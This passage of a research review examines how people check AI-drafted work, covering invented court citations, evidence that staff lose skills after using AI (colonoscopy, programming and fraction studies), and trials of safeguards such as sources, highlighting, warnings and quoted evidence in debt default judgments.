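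The Georgia case is the clearest example of a court relying on invented cases. In some American courts, the winning side drafts the order for the judge to sign. Here the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two cases that did not exist, and the trial judge signed it. When the wife appealed, the lawyer's response cited more invented cases, including one to support a request for legal fees. The judge had treated one side's document as a neutral draft, as a busy manager might treat an AI summary.

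All three errors were found because someone on the losing side had a reason to examine the order and knew how to check the law. Clients of advice agencies and social services rarely have anyone to do this for them. When a debt client receives a confidently worded letter about her court date, no opposing lawyer reads it, and she trusts the agency because it is on her side.

### How checks fail, and the errors nobody counts

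A detailed investigation can show where a check failed. In Victoria, a manager signed a report that contradicted itself. The West Midlands force passed on a claim without finding its source, and the two federal courts issued orders before review. One case is enough to show that a check can fail, and other organisations that use the same check can look for the same weakness.

Documented cases can't show how often errors occur. American state courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, so a database of 1,200 cases worldwide could mean that errors are very rare or that very few are detected. The total would also grow if opposing lawyers checked more citations.

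*Flow-by-Flow* expresses the problem in a formula. If an organisation produces *V* documents, the chance of an error in each is *p* and the chance of detecting an error is *d*, then

$$\text{detected errors} = Vpd \qquad\qquad \text{undetected errors} = Vp(1-d)$$

Suppose a service drafts 10,000 letters and 5% contain an error. If staff catch one error in five before the letters go out, they record 100 errors and miss 400. If they become less careful and catch only one in ten, they record 50 and miss 450. The records would show half as many errors even though more clients had received a wrong letter.

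The chance of detection also varies with the kind of error. Anyone can search for a cited book or judgment and find that it does not exist, without seeing the client's file or knowing the case, but no similar search can find a fact missing from a social worker's note. Invented references can therefore be checked for in bulk. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two likely fabricated references, all of which had passed peer review.

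The public record therefore makes invented sources look more common than other errors. If 100 documents contain an invented source and another 100 omit something important, but people find 60 of the first group and only five of the second, invented sources will look 12 times as common as omissions.

OVIC's guidance includes an invented example of an error that is hard to notice. A woman sends a regulator a 20-page complaint about a government department, describing serious harm and asking for $20,000. An officer uses AI to shorten it to two pages and sends the summary to the department. The summary plays down the harm, so the department offers $1,000. She refuses, and the regulator closes the complaint. She learns about the summary only because she asks how anyone could read her complaint and care so little. If she had not asked, the file would have shown only a dispute that the two sides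 could not settle.

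## Effects on staff skill and judgement over time

After a year of approving AI-drafted letters, an adviser may find it harder to write a letter alone or to notice when a draft is wrong. Short experiments show fairly clearly that people can learn less when AI does the work for them. The evidence that experienced staff lose skills is weaker, and the two main studies disagree.

### Bad decisions today and lost skills later

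A doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis has made a bad decision, but may still diagnose later patients well without AI. Experiments that plant errors in the AI's output measure such decisions, but they can't measure a lasting loss of skill, which shows only when the person works without the tool.

To measure a lasting loss of skill, researchers have to test people without AI, let them use it for months and then test them without it again. They also need a comparison group that never uses AI. Suppose advisers write 90% of test letters correctly before a service introduces AI and 84% a year later, while colleagues without AI fall from 90% to 88%, perhaps because the rules became more complicated. Subtracting the colleagues' two-point fall from the advisers' six-point fall leaves a loss of about four percentage points due to AI. Another test after the advisers had worked for a few weeks without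 AI would show whether they had lost the skill or were only out of practice.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) uses a short version of this design with logic puzzles. People took a test without AI, did more puzzles with AI help available on request, and then took another test without AI. The results suggest that people's skills developed less when AI help replaced their own reasoning.

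New staff face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", to distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already had. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people learn something false from the AI's mistakes. For example, a trainee who reads many letters that confuse two court forms may start to confuse them too. Testing trainees before and after training won't reveal never-skilling, because they may improve and still end up behind trainees who learned without AI. Researchers have to compare the two groups.

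### What 319 knowledge workers reported

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically, for example by checking the accuracy of some code, during 59% of them.

People who were more confident that AI could do a task were less likely to report critical thinking, with the odds about halving for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. People who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report it, with odds about 30% higher for each point. One sales representative reported having a daily quota to meet and little time to think about what the AI produced.

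The survey can't show that trusting AI makes people think less, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The difficulty of the task could explain the pattern, since people may trust AI with easy tasks, such as tidying up an email, that need little thought anyway. Someone may also be confident in a tool because they have checked it carefully many times. To test whether confidence changes behaviour, researchers would have to change people's confidence at random and then watch what they did. Jones and colleagues did something similar when they told only some students whether an adviser's earlier answers had been right.

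Self-reports have other weaknesses. Some people in the survey confused putting less effort into a task with thinking about it less critically, especially when they liked the AI's answer. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not notice, or may play down, how far their own skills have declined. A single survey also can't show change over time, since a worker who thinks little about AI output may have thought just as little about a colleague's draft five years ago.

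### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a non-generative AI tool used in colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video, and from then on it was on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

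The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Because the software was off in all these examinations, the doctors can't have been following its wrong suggestions. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it, and it had no comparison group of centres without the tool. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall, and several details give reason for caution:

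- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.
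- Even with AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the rate before its introduction. That gap could be chance, but 20 earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight points on average. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates, as could a general drop in the doctors' attention.
- About two-thirds of the shortfall came from examinations by the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance. An unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary period, whatever tools people use.
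- The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who use AI may practise one part of the job less and give more attention to others. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

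If AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably still knew what an adenoma looks like. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose that knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. A doctor used to seeing the software's marks on the screen may search less thoroughly without them. A few weeks without the software might restore the habit of searching thoroughly, but the study did not test this.

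### A longer study in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline over three years. Half the examination rooms at one Japanese centre had a similar tool, and the researchers compared 4,712 patients with similar characteristics. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived got better at finding them without it, while those who had found fewer did not change significantly.

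Three years is a much better test of lasting effects than three months. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, points out that the study covered a single centre and that its team included developers of the software. The editorial also suggests that the Polish decline occurred mainly among less experienced doctors, which can't be right because all 19 doctors were highly experienced.

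Other professions should be careful about applying either result to their own work. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* treats the Polish study as a warning for mental health care, but spotting a growth on video has little in common with assessing a patient's distress. *Beyond Time Saved* cautions that evidence about AI recommendations doesn't directly apply to tools that write clinical notes, whose typical errors are omissions and unnoticed changes to the account.

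### Programmers learning something new

Evidence about learning is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write both programs in full. They all then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

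The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Scientific American. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. AI did not reliably make people faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The typical programmer working without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer using it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned how Trio worked by fixing their own errors. If so, the programmers who used AI missed practice they would need later to find mistakes in AI-written code.

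Some people used AI and still learned. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 programmers with AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
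| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, much the same as programmers who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. Still, the way someone uses AI probably matters. Typing out the AI's code made no notable difference compared with pasting it, which suggests that understanding the code matters more than spending time on it. A trainee adviser would likely learn more by asking the AI why a client has 14 days to reply than by asking it for the finished letter.

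The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last. The programmers also received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, whereas someone who needed Trio for their job would have more reason to learn it. Newer tools could make the problem worse, because they write whole programs with little human involvement. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that such tools improved productivity but harmed understanding.

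### When the help stops

People can do worse on their own after using AI for only a few minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone did three more without it. In the more reliable of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems and the others solved 77%.

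Within the AI group, people who had mostly asked for answers scored 65%, those who had asked for hints scored 76% and those who said they hadn't used the AI scored 89%. But this last group scored 12 points higher than the comparison group, although neither had used AI help. People who chose to ask for answers therefore probably differed from the rest in other ways, even though the groups had done about equally well on a short test at the start. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so some people may have been able to solve the final problems without the AI but unwilling to make the effort.

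Longer studies of students and programmers also link AI use to weaker learning, though the cause is less certain. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary school students. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those linked to elite contest teams. People who were already struggling may have turned to AI more, so AI may not have caused the slower progress.

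AI can also change how trainees learn from colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, most of whom said they learned faster but less deeply with AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues basic questions. This saves senior colleagues time but gives them fewer chances to notice what a trainee has misunderstood. A debt adviser who asks a chatbot about every unfamiliar rule may seem more competent to a supervisor than one who keeps asking for help.

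These studies provide little evidence about social work, nursing, advice and law, where the work and the pressures are different. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most experiments use short tasks, students or a single occupation, and calls for studies that follow people at work over time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the largest records of AI use contain no measure of learning, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

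An organisation that introduces a tool in stages could help fill this gap by choosing at random which teams start first, and asking every team to write up the same few test calls without AI before the launch and six months after it. But keeping the comparison group away from AI would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

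### AI help for newer staff

AI can also spread good practice. Shen and Tamkin cite a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems staff resolved by 15% on average. Less experienced staff usually gained most in that study and in others on consulting, legal questions and writing. The Colorado benefits tool, which learned from experienced examiners' questions, seemed to help the two weaker examiners in the same way. Clients benefit immediately, whether or not new staff learn anything.

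The gains from using AI don't always last when people stop using it. Shen and Tamkin describe research in which AI improved people's writing but not the work they did alone afterwards. In another study, consultants without technical training could do data analysis with AI but lost the ability when they no longer had the tool. The researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

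AI help doesn't always harm learning. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that people did worse after losing access to AI, and those with less education did slightly better than similar people who had never had it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with an LLM or with traditional materials, and those with the LLM performed better on average. A tool that explains an answer may affect learning differently from one that only supplies it.

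### Which skills staff need to check AI's work

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few people regret that accountants no longer do long division by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilot, and argue that it is safe to let some skills go if institutions preserve the ones people need when the tool is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

The comparison with calculators works best for tasks that AI almost never gets wrong. A calculator gives the right answer whenever someone enters the right numbers, and a person who has forgotten long division can still notice that a result is ten times too big. Spelling and layout are similar, because LLMs make few mistakes in them and most readers can spot those. Knowing the correct advice is different, because AI still gets it wrong fairly often, as in National Debtline's pilots.

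Shen and Tamkin divide programming into four skills and consider which of them people need to supervise AI. Their division also works fairly well for debt advice:

| Programming skill | Its use when AI writes the code | Equivalent in debt advice |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Remembering exact commands matters less | Spelling, layout and standard phrases |
| Reading code | Understanding what the code will do | Seeing what the letter tells the client to do |
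| Finding errors | Noticing a fault and working out its cause | Tracing a wrong figure to the call or an old record |
| Understanding concepts | Judging whether the approach is suitable | Knowing which rules apply to this client |

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* suggests that doctors may need to memorise less and become better at checking what AI produces. But checking depends partly on memory, because an adviser has to know enough to suspect a sentence is wrong before looking up the rule. Spotting an omission takes even more knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 58 of the 319 workers described difficulties in judging AI's answers, such as not knowing enough about the subject.

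Writing the note is the hardest skill to classify. A social worker who writes up a visit has to decide what mattered, and may realise only while writing that a child's account contradicts the parents'. If AI writes the first draft, the social worker may never have to work out what mattered. But a social worker who doesn't have to type may listen more closely and notice the contradiction during the visit. To find out which effect is larger, a council could decide at random whether social workers write their own note or check an AI draft, then ask them what risks the child faces without letting them look at the note.

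## Trials of ways to make people check better

Most safeguards that researchers have tested make people either more or less willing to accept AI advice, without helping them tell right advice from wrong. The more promising ones draw attention to a particular doubtful figure or make an answer quick to check.

A trial of a safeguard needs to measure both how much wrong advice people accept and how much right advice they reject. Suppose a new warning makes an adviser more suspicious. In a batch of 100 letters, the adviser catches four of the ten wrong ones instead of two, but rejects 20 of the 90 sound ones instead of two. The organisation would do 18 more needless rewrites to stop two more wrong letters. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong letter might lead to a client losing her home, but a report that "the warning doubled the number of errors caught" would leave out the needless rewrites.

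Pay combined with feedback helped people in the puzzle experiments tell right answers from wrong ones, but doctors were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. Most other trials have changed what people see on the screen.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations seem likely to help people check an LLM's answers, since people can't spot bad reasoning they can't see. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations with 308 adults online. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

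The researchers chose questions that most people in an earlier group got wrong, so the wrong answer was usually the more tempting one. When Theta gave a bare answer, people ended up agreeing with 78% of its wrong answers and 67% of its right ones. Explanations raised both figures, to 83% and 78%. Sources without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68% and raised agreement with right ones to 73%, but people took about 20 seconds longer per question.

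People opened a link for only about 28% of the answers that had sources and no explanation. If those checks caused the whole ten-point fall, roughly one check in three kept someone from accepting a wrong answer. When a wrong answer had both sources and an explanation, people opened a link 22% of the time and agreed with the answer 77% of the time, almost as often as when it had neither. An office that wants staff to open the source may therefore do better to pair the link with a short answer than with a persuasive paragraph.

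Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. But an organisation can't count on wrong answers to come with contradictions, and readers don't always notice them. The manager in Victoria approved a report with two incompatible accounts of the same doll.

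Showing an AI's sources can also mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. Doctors who had been wrong also adopted the AI's right answer more often when a source seemed to support it (77% of the time, compared with 34% when none did).

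These numbers are small, and the sources may not have caused the difference, because a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources generously. It was still reasonable for the doctors to be guided by the sources, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors judged that a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the rest.

The links in Kim's experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, so opening one could reveal the mistake. But a link can also appear to confirm a wrong answer, as a link to the rule for working-age clients would seem to do in the Los Angeles question about medical expenses. Links also do little about omissions, because if an answer leaves out a deadline, it has no sentence about the deadline to attach a link to.

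### When the AI's assessments agree

Showing people more of how an AI reached its answer can raise their accuracy without making them better at catching its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 adverts were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed every advert and was right in 75% of cases, according to three car experts. One group saw only its overall verdict. Another also saw an explanation and two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Two more groups saw either the explanation or the separate verdicts.

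People with the fullest display made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the verdict. The improvement came entirely from following right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%). When the advice was wrong, people with the fullest display overrode it less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Since three-quarters of the advice was right, the two rates combine as follows:

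$$\text{verdict only: } 0.75 \times 67.8\% + 0.25 \times 43.8\% = 61.8\%$$

$$\text{fullest display: } 0.75 \times 77.4\% + 0.25 \times 35.4\% = 66.9\%$$

Someone who accepted every AI verdict without looking at the car would have scored 75%, more than either group. Judging people by accuracy alone therefore favours those who don't check whenever the AI is more accurate than they are.

For every 100 adverts, the fullest display prevented about seven needless rejections of right advice but let through about two more errors. It therefore did more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Accepting a letter with the wrong court date would easily pass that threshold, because rewriting a sound letter takes minutes.

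The fall from 43.8% to 35.4% could be due to chance, as each group saw only 240 pieces of wrong advice. The evidence is a little stronger across all four groups, where people who saw the separate verdicts caught 35.8% of errors, compared with 41.9% for those who didn't. Explanations had no clear effect on how many errors people caught.

Seeing the two verdicts agree seems to have reassured people. When the photographs and the technical details led to the same verdict, showing people this agreement cut the share of errors they caught from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, people caught about 46% of errors whether or not they were shown the conflict. Agreement was very weak evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen adverts so that the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, and the same model had produced both.

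A tool that shows an adviser the message "call and client record agree" could have the same effect. If the adviser read last year's rent aloud from the record and the client didn't correct it, the transcript would match the record even though both were wrong.

### Warnings and highlighted text

The easiest safeguard to add is a line saying that AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* finds that general warnings like this have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods it reviews. In one study, ChatGPT's standard warning made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Specific warnings look more promising. In research the review cites, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. This suggests that "this tool often leaves out deadlines" should help an adviser more than "check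 all output carefully".

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo and colleagues, 2024) compared a warning with two other methods. The study gave 400 people two questions from the American law school admission test and two pictures of objects, such as jellybeans, to count by eye. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was bad about half the time, and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw words highlighted where the model's prediction of the next word was uncertain, and a fourth saw advice that implied the answer without stating it.

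The reminder did better than research on warnings would suggest. On the law questions, it was the only method that clearly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed. But no group's final accuracy differed significantly from that of the group with plain advice. Overall, the three methods reduced overreliance without generally improving appropriate reliance. People saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that staff who see it every day may learn to ignore it.

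Highlighting worked much better in an experiment on shopping for cars. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, people with an LLM took about half as long as people with an ordinary search engine and did equally well on easy comparisons. In the last comparison, which included a car whose cargo space the LLM tended to get wrong, 47% of people with the LLM chose correctly, compared with 93% with the search engine.

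In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an LLM, and some saw doubtful measurements highlighted in red. On the hard comparison, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlighting and 58% of those who also saw high-confidence measurements highlighted in green. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was about the same with or without highlighting. Most people without highlighting decided after one question, while most of those with it asked at least two. Both groups rated the tool about equally reliable, so the highlighting seems to have helped people see what to check without making them distrust the tool.

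However, the researchers had made the highlighting unusually helpful. They set up the hard comparison so that the first answer was likely to contain a measurement that was both doubtful and wrong, and they gave the model the correct figures for any later question. In Bo's experiment, the highlights came from the model's real uncertainty about its wording, and they did not clearly help. Such highlights can mark a word only because a synonym would have fit as well, and can miss a bad argument if the model had little uncertainty about its wording. Highlighting may therefore work better for dates and sums of money than for reasoning.

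False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a tool highlights 80% of wrong figures and 10% of right ones. If 5 in every 100 figures are wrong, it highlights four wrong figures and nine or ten right ones. About seven in ten highlights would be false alarms, and an adviser might soon start ignoring the highlights. As the tool gets fewer figures wrong, a larger share of its highlights will be false alarms unless the highlighting also improves.

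### Ratings from other AI models

Qazi and colleagues, who had found that planted errors misled trained doctors, later tested a more elaborate signal. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. About half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green light. The score was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different families.

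Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 15 points higher. But some of the gain may have come from green lights encouraging doctors to follow good recommendations, and the overall score doesn't separate that effect from doctors rejecting bad ones. The trial tested both signals together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure helped beyond the lights.

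The lights may work less well outside an experiment. The researchers planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and a green light would appear beside a wrong answer. Mishra's results suggest that people would find such agreement reassuring. Before buying the lights, an organisation could test them cheaply by collecting real errors from its own tool and counting how many get a green light.

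### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

An AI could also avoid some errors by giving no answer when it is unsure, but people may then treat its remaining answers differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Some always received advice from the AI. The rest were told that the AI gave advice only when this was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle questions. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions.

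The 30% of people who rated their financial skills highest switched 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes declined to answer, and 38% if it never had. Everyone else switched 68% of the time if it had declined and 73% if it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who rated themselves highest also found the advice less tiring when there was less of it.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results can't show whether people would have accepted more errors. There is some reason to worry that they would, because the AI withheld advice at random and the experts trusted the remaining advice more, though it was no better. If a real tool chose poorly which questions to decline, experienced staff might follow its mistakes more readily too.

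Declining to answer still has a direct benefit that the experiment left out, because nobody can accept a wrong answer that the tool doesn't give. If a letter said "deadline not found" where the deadline should be, the adviser would also have to deal with an omission that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs force people to think before they can accept an AI's answer. People may have to give their own answer first, wait before seeing the AI's, or ask to see it. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps with people making decisions about nutrition. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports that the steps reduced overreliance but that people preferred less demanding designs.

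Later experiments show that much overreliance remains even when people decide first. The 46 doctors who answered questions about skin conditions all recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, but they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 17 of the 48 cases where this could happen. Everyone in Bo's experiment also answered alone first. On the law questions, their accuracy rose from 36% to 46% after the advice, but it would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. A pause doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Mishra's participants had to look at each advert for at least 20 seconds, and every group accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

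None of these experiments included a group that skipped the forced step, so they can't show how much the step helped. Bo and colleagues think showing advice alongside the question makes overreliance artificially high, because people have less reason to engage with the problem.

The researchers' own forcing step was to give advice that implied an answer without stating it. In the counting task, for example, the advice left out the final calculation. People gave this advice less weight than plain advice, and some moved their answers away from the recommended one or past it, which suggests that they had trouble working out what the advice recommended. Making advice hard to use can stop people from benefiting from right answers as well as from copying wrong ones.

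Islam and colleagues studied compulsory checkpoints, where software won't continue until a person approves its work. Their tool helps researchers review published literature, and users must approve the search, the choice of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 users said they had high trust in its summaries without further checking. Users who expected to save more time tended to report more trust. The survey measured opinions and had no comparison group, so those who reported high trust may have checked carefully anyway. However, people can approve work at a checkpoint without reading it.

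For letters, an adviser could decide first by noting the deadline, the amount and the next step before opening the draft. This would take a minute or so after the call and give them something to compare the draft with, which should help most with spotting omissions. None of these trials tested it on letters. Advisers who dislike the extra step may copy the notes from the draft afterwards, so a service would need to record the notes before the draft appears.

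### Court cases with the evidence attached

When someone doesn't respond to a claim for debt, an American court can rule for the company without a hearing, which is called a default judgment. Court staff are supposed to check that the paperwork justifies the judgment, and in Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and that 10% should have led to a smaller one.

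They then built an assistant with GPT-4.1 that checks each case against seven legal requirements. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passage or table it relied on, with a link to the highlighted page. The software searches for every quotation in the original file and discards any it can't find. This removes fabricated quotations, but the assistant can still misread a real one.

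After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those with it judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also took about a quarter less time, roughly 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. Accuracy rose from 86% to 95% on whether the evidence supported the balance owed, but only from 90% to 91% on whether the company had asked for more than it originally claimed, which takes little searching.

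On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone, although the margins were too small to rule out chance. The Los Angeles caseworkers did worse than their chatbot at every level of quality, but they could check it only against memory, while the students could compare a date with the original document in seconds.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that students without it avoided. The trial had no group with the same recommendations but without quotations, so some or all of the gain could have come from the recommendations alone. It also included few seriously defective cases. In the 11 reviews where a defect should have stopped the judgment, students with the assistant caught nine and those without it caught eight. The evidence is better for overstated amounts, where students with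 the assistant caught 17 of 18 and those without it caught 11 of 18. Court staff know the work better than students but have less time, so they might gain more from the assistant or check it less.

### Better judgement or just more trust

Each row compares using an AI with the method to using the same AI without it, except the last row, where the comparison group had no AI. The trials define acceptance differently, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. A dash means there is no directly comparable figure.

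| Method | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Accuracy and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim) | 78% → 83% | 33% → 22% | 58 → 64 seconds per question |
| Sources (Kim) | 78% → 68% | 33% → 27% | 58 → 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources (Kim) | 78% → 77% | 33% → 20% | 58 → 82 seconds |
| Explanations and separate verdicts (Mishra) | 56% → 65% | 32% → 23% | 61.8% → 66.9% correct |
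| Reminder to verify (Bo) | Fell | – | No clear change in accuracy |
| Highlighting (Spatharioti) | – | – | 26% → 53–58% correct on the hard task, with more follow-up questions |
| Accuracy figure and traffic lights (Qazi) | – | – | Score up 7.6 points |
| Declining to answer, self-rated experts (Wolczynski) | Not tested | 62% → 47% | – |
| Declining to answer, everyone else (Wolczynski) | Not tested | 27% → 32% | – |
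| Recommendations with quoted evidence (Worledge) | Less than half | – | 88% → 94% correct, 26% less time |

Researchers can separate better judgement from a change in trust by subtracting the share of wrong advice people accept from the share of right advice they accept. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong accepts both equally often and scores zero. In Mishra's experiment, the score was about 12 points with the verdict alone and 13 with the fullest display. People had become more trusting but hardly any better at judging. In Kim's experiment, the score rose from −11 with a bare answer to +5 with sources. Explanations alone raised it to about −5, but people also accepted more wrong answers.

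Providing sources has the best direct evidence of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, provided that the source would expose the mistake. Highlighting probably helps too when it marks the right figures, since it doubled accuracy on the hard comparison without reducing it on the easy ones. Qazi's lights may also help. Explanations and extra verdicts mostly make people more trusting, and advice that only implies its answer makes them less so. The reminder to verify improved judgement on one of Bo's two tasks, which is weak support for a notice that staff would see on every letter.

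Making people more trusting can help. The Los Angeles caseworkers rejected a lot of correct advice from an excellent chatbot, and a good explanation might have persuaded them to use more of it. But the same explanation would do harm in a service where staff already approve nearly everything, so an organisation needs to know whether its staff trust the tool too little or too much before choosing a remedy.

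## Fact-checking and sign-off rules in organisations

Organisations rely most on human sign-off, a rule that a named person must approve AI-assisted work before anyone uses it. Such rules usually specify who is responsible, but seldom how to check the work. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions that the Social Care Institute for Excellence held that summer with English councils, technology suppliers and other organisations. Participants widely supported keeping a "human in the loop", but asked what meaningful review looks like when staff are busy.

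### Deciding which tasks may use AI

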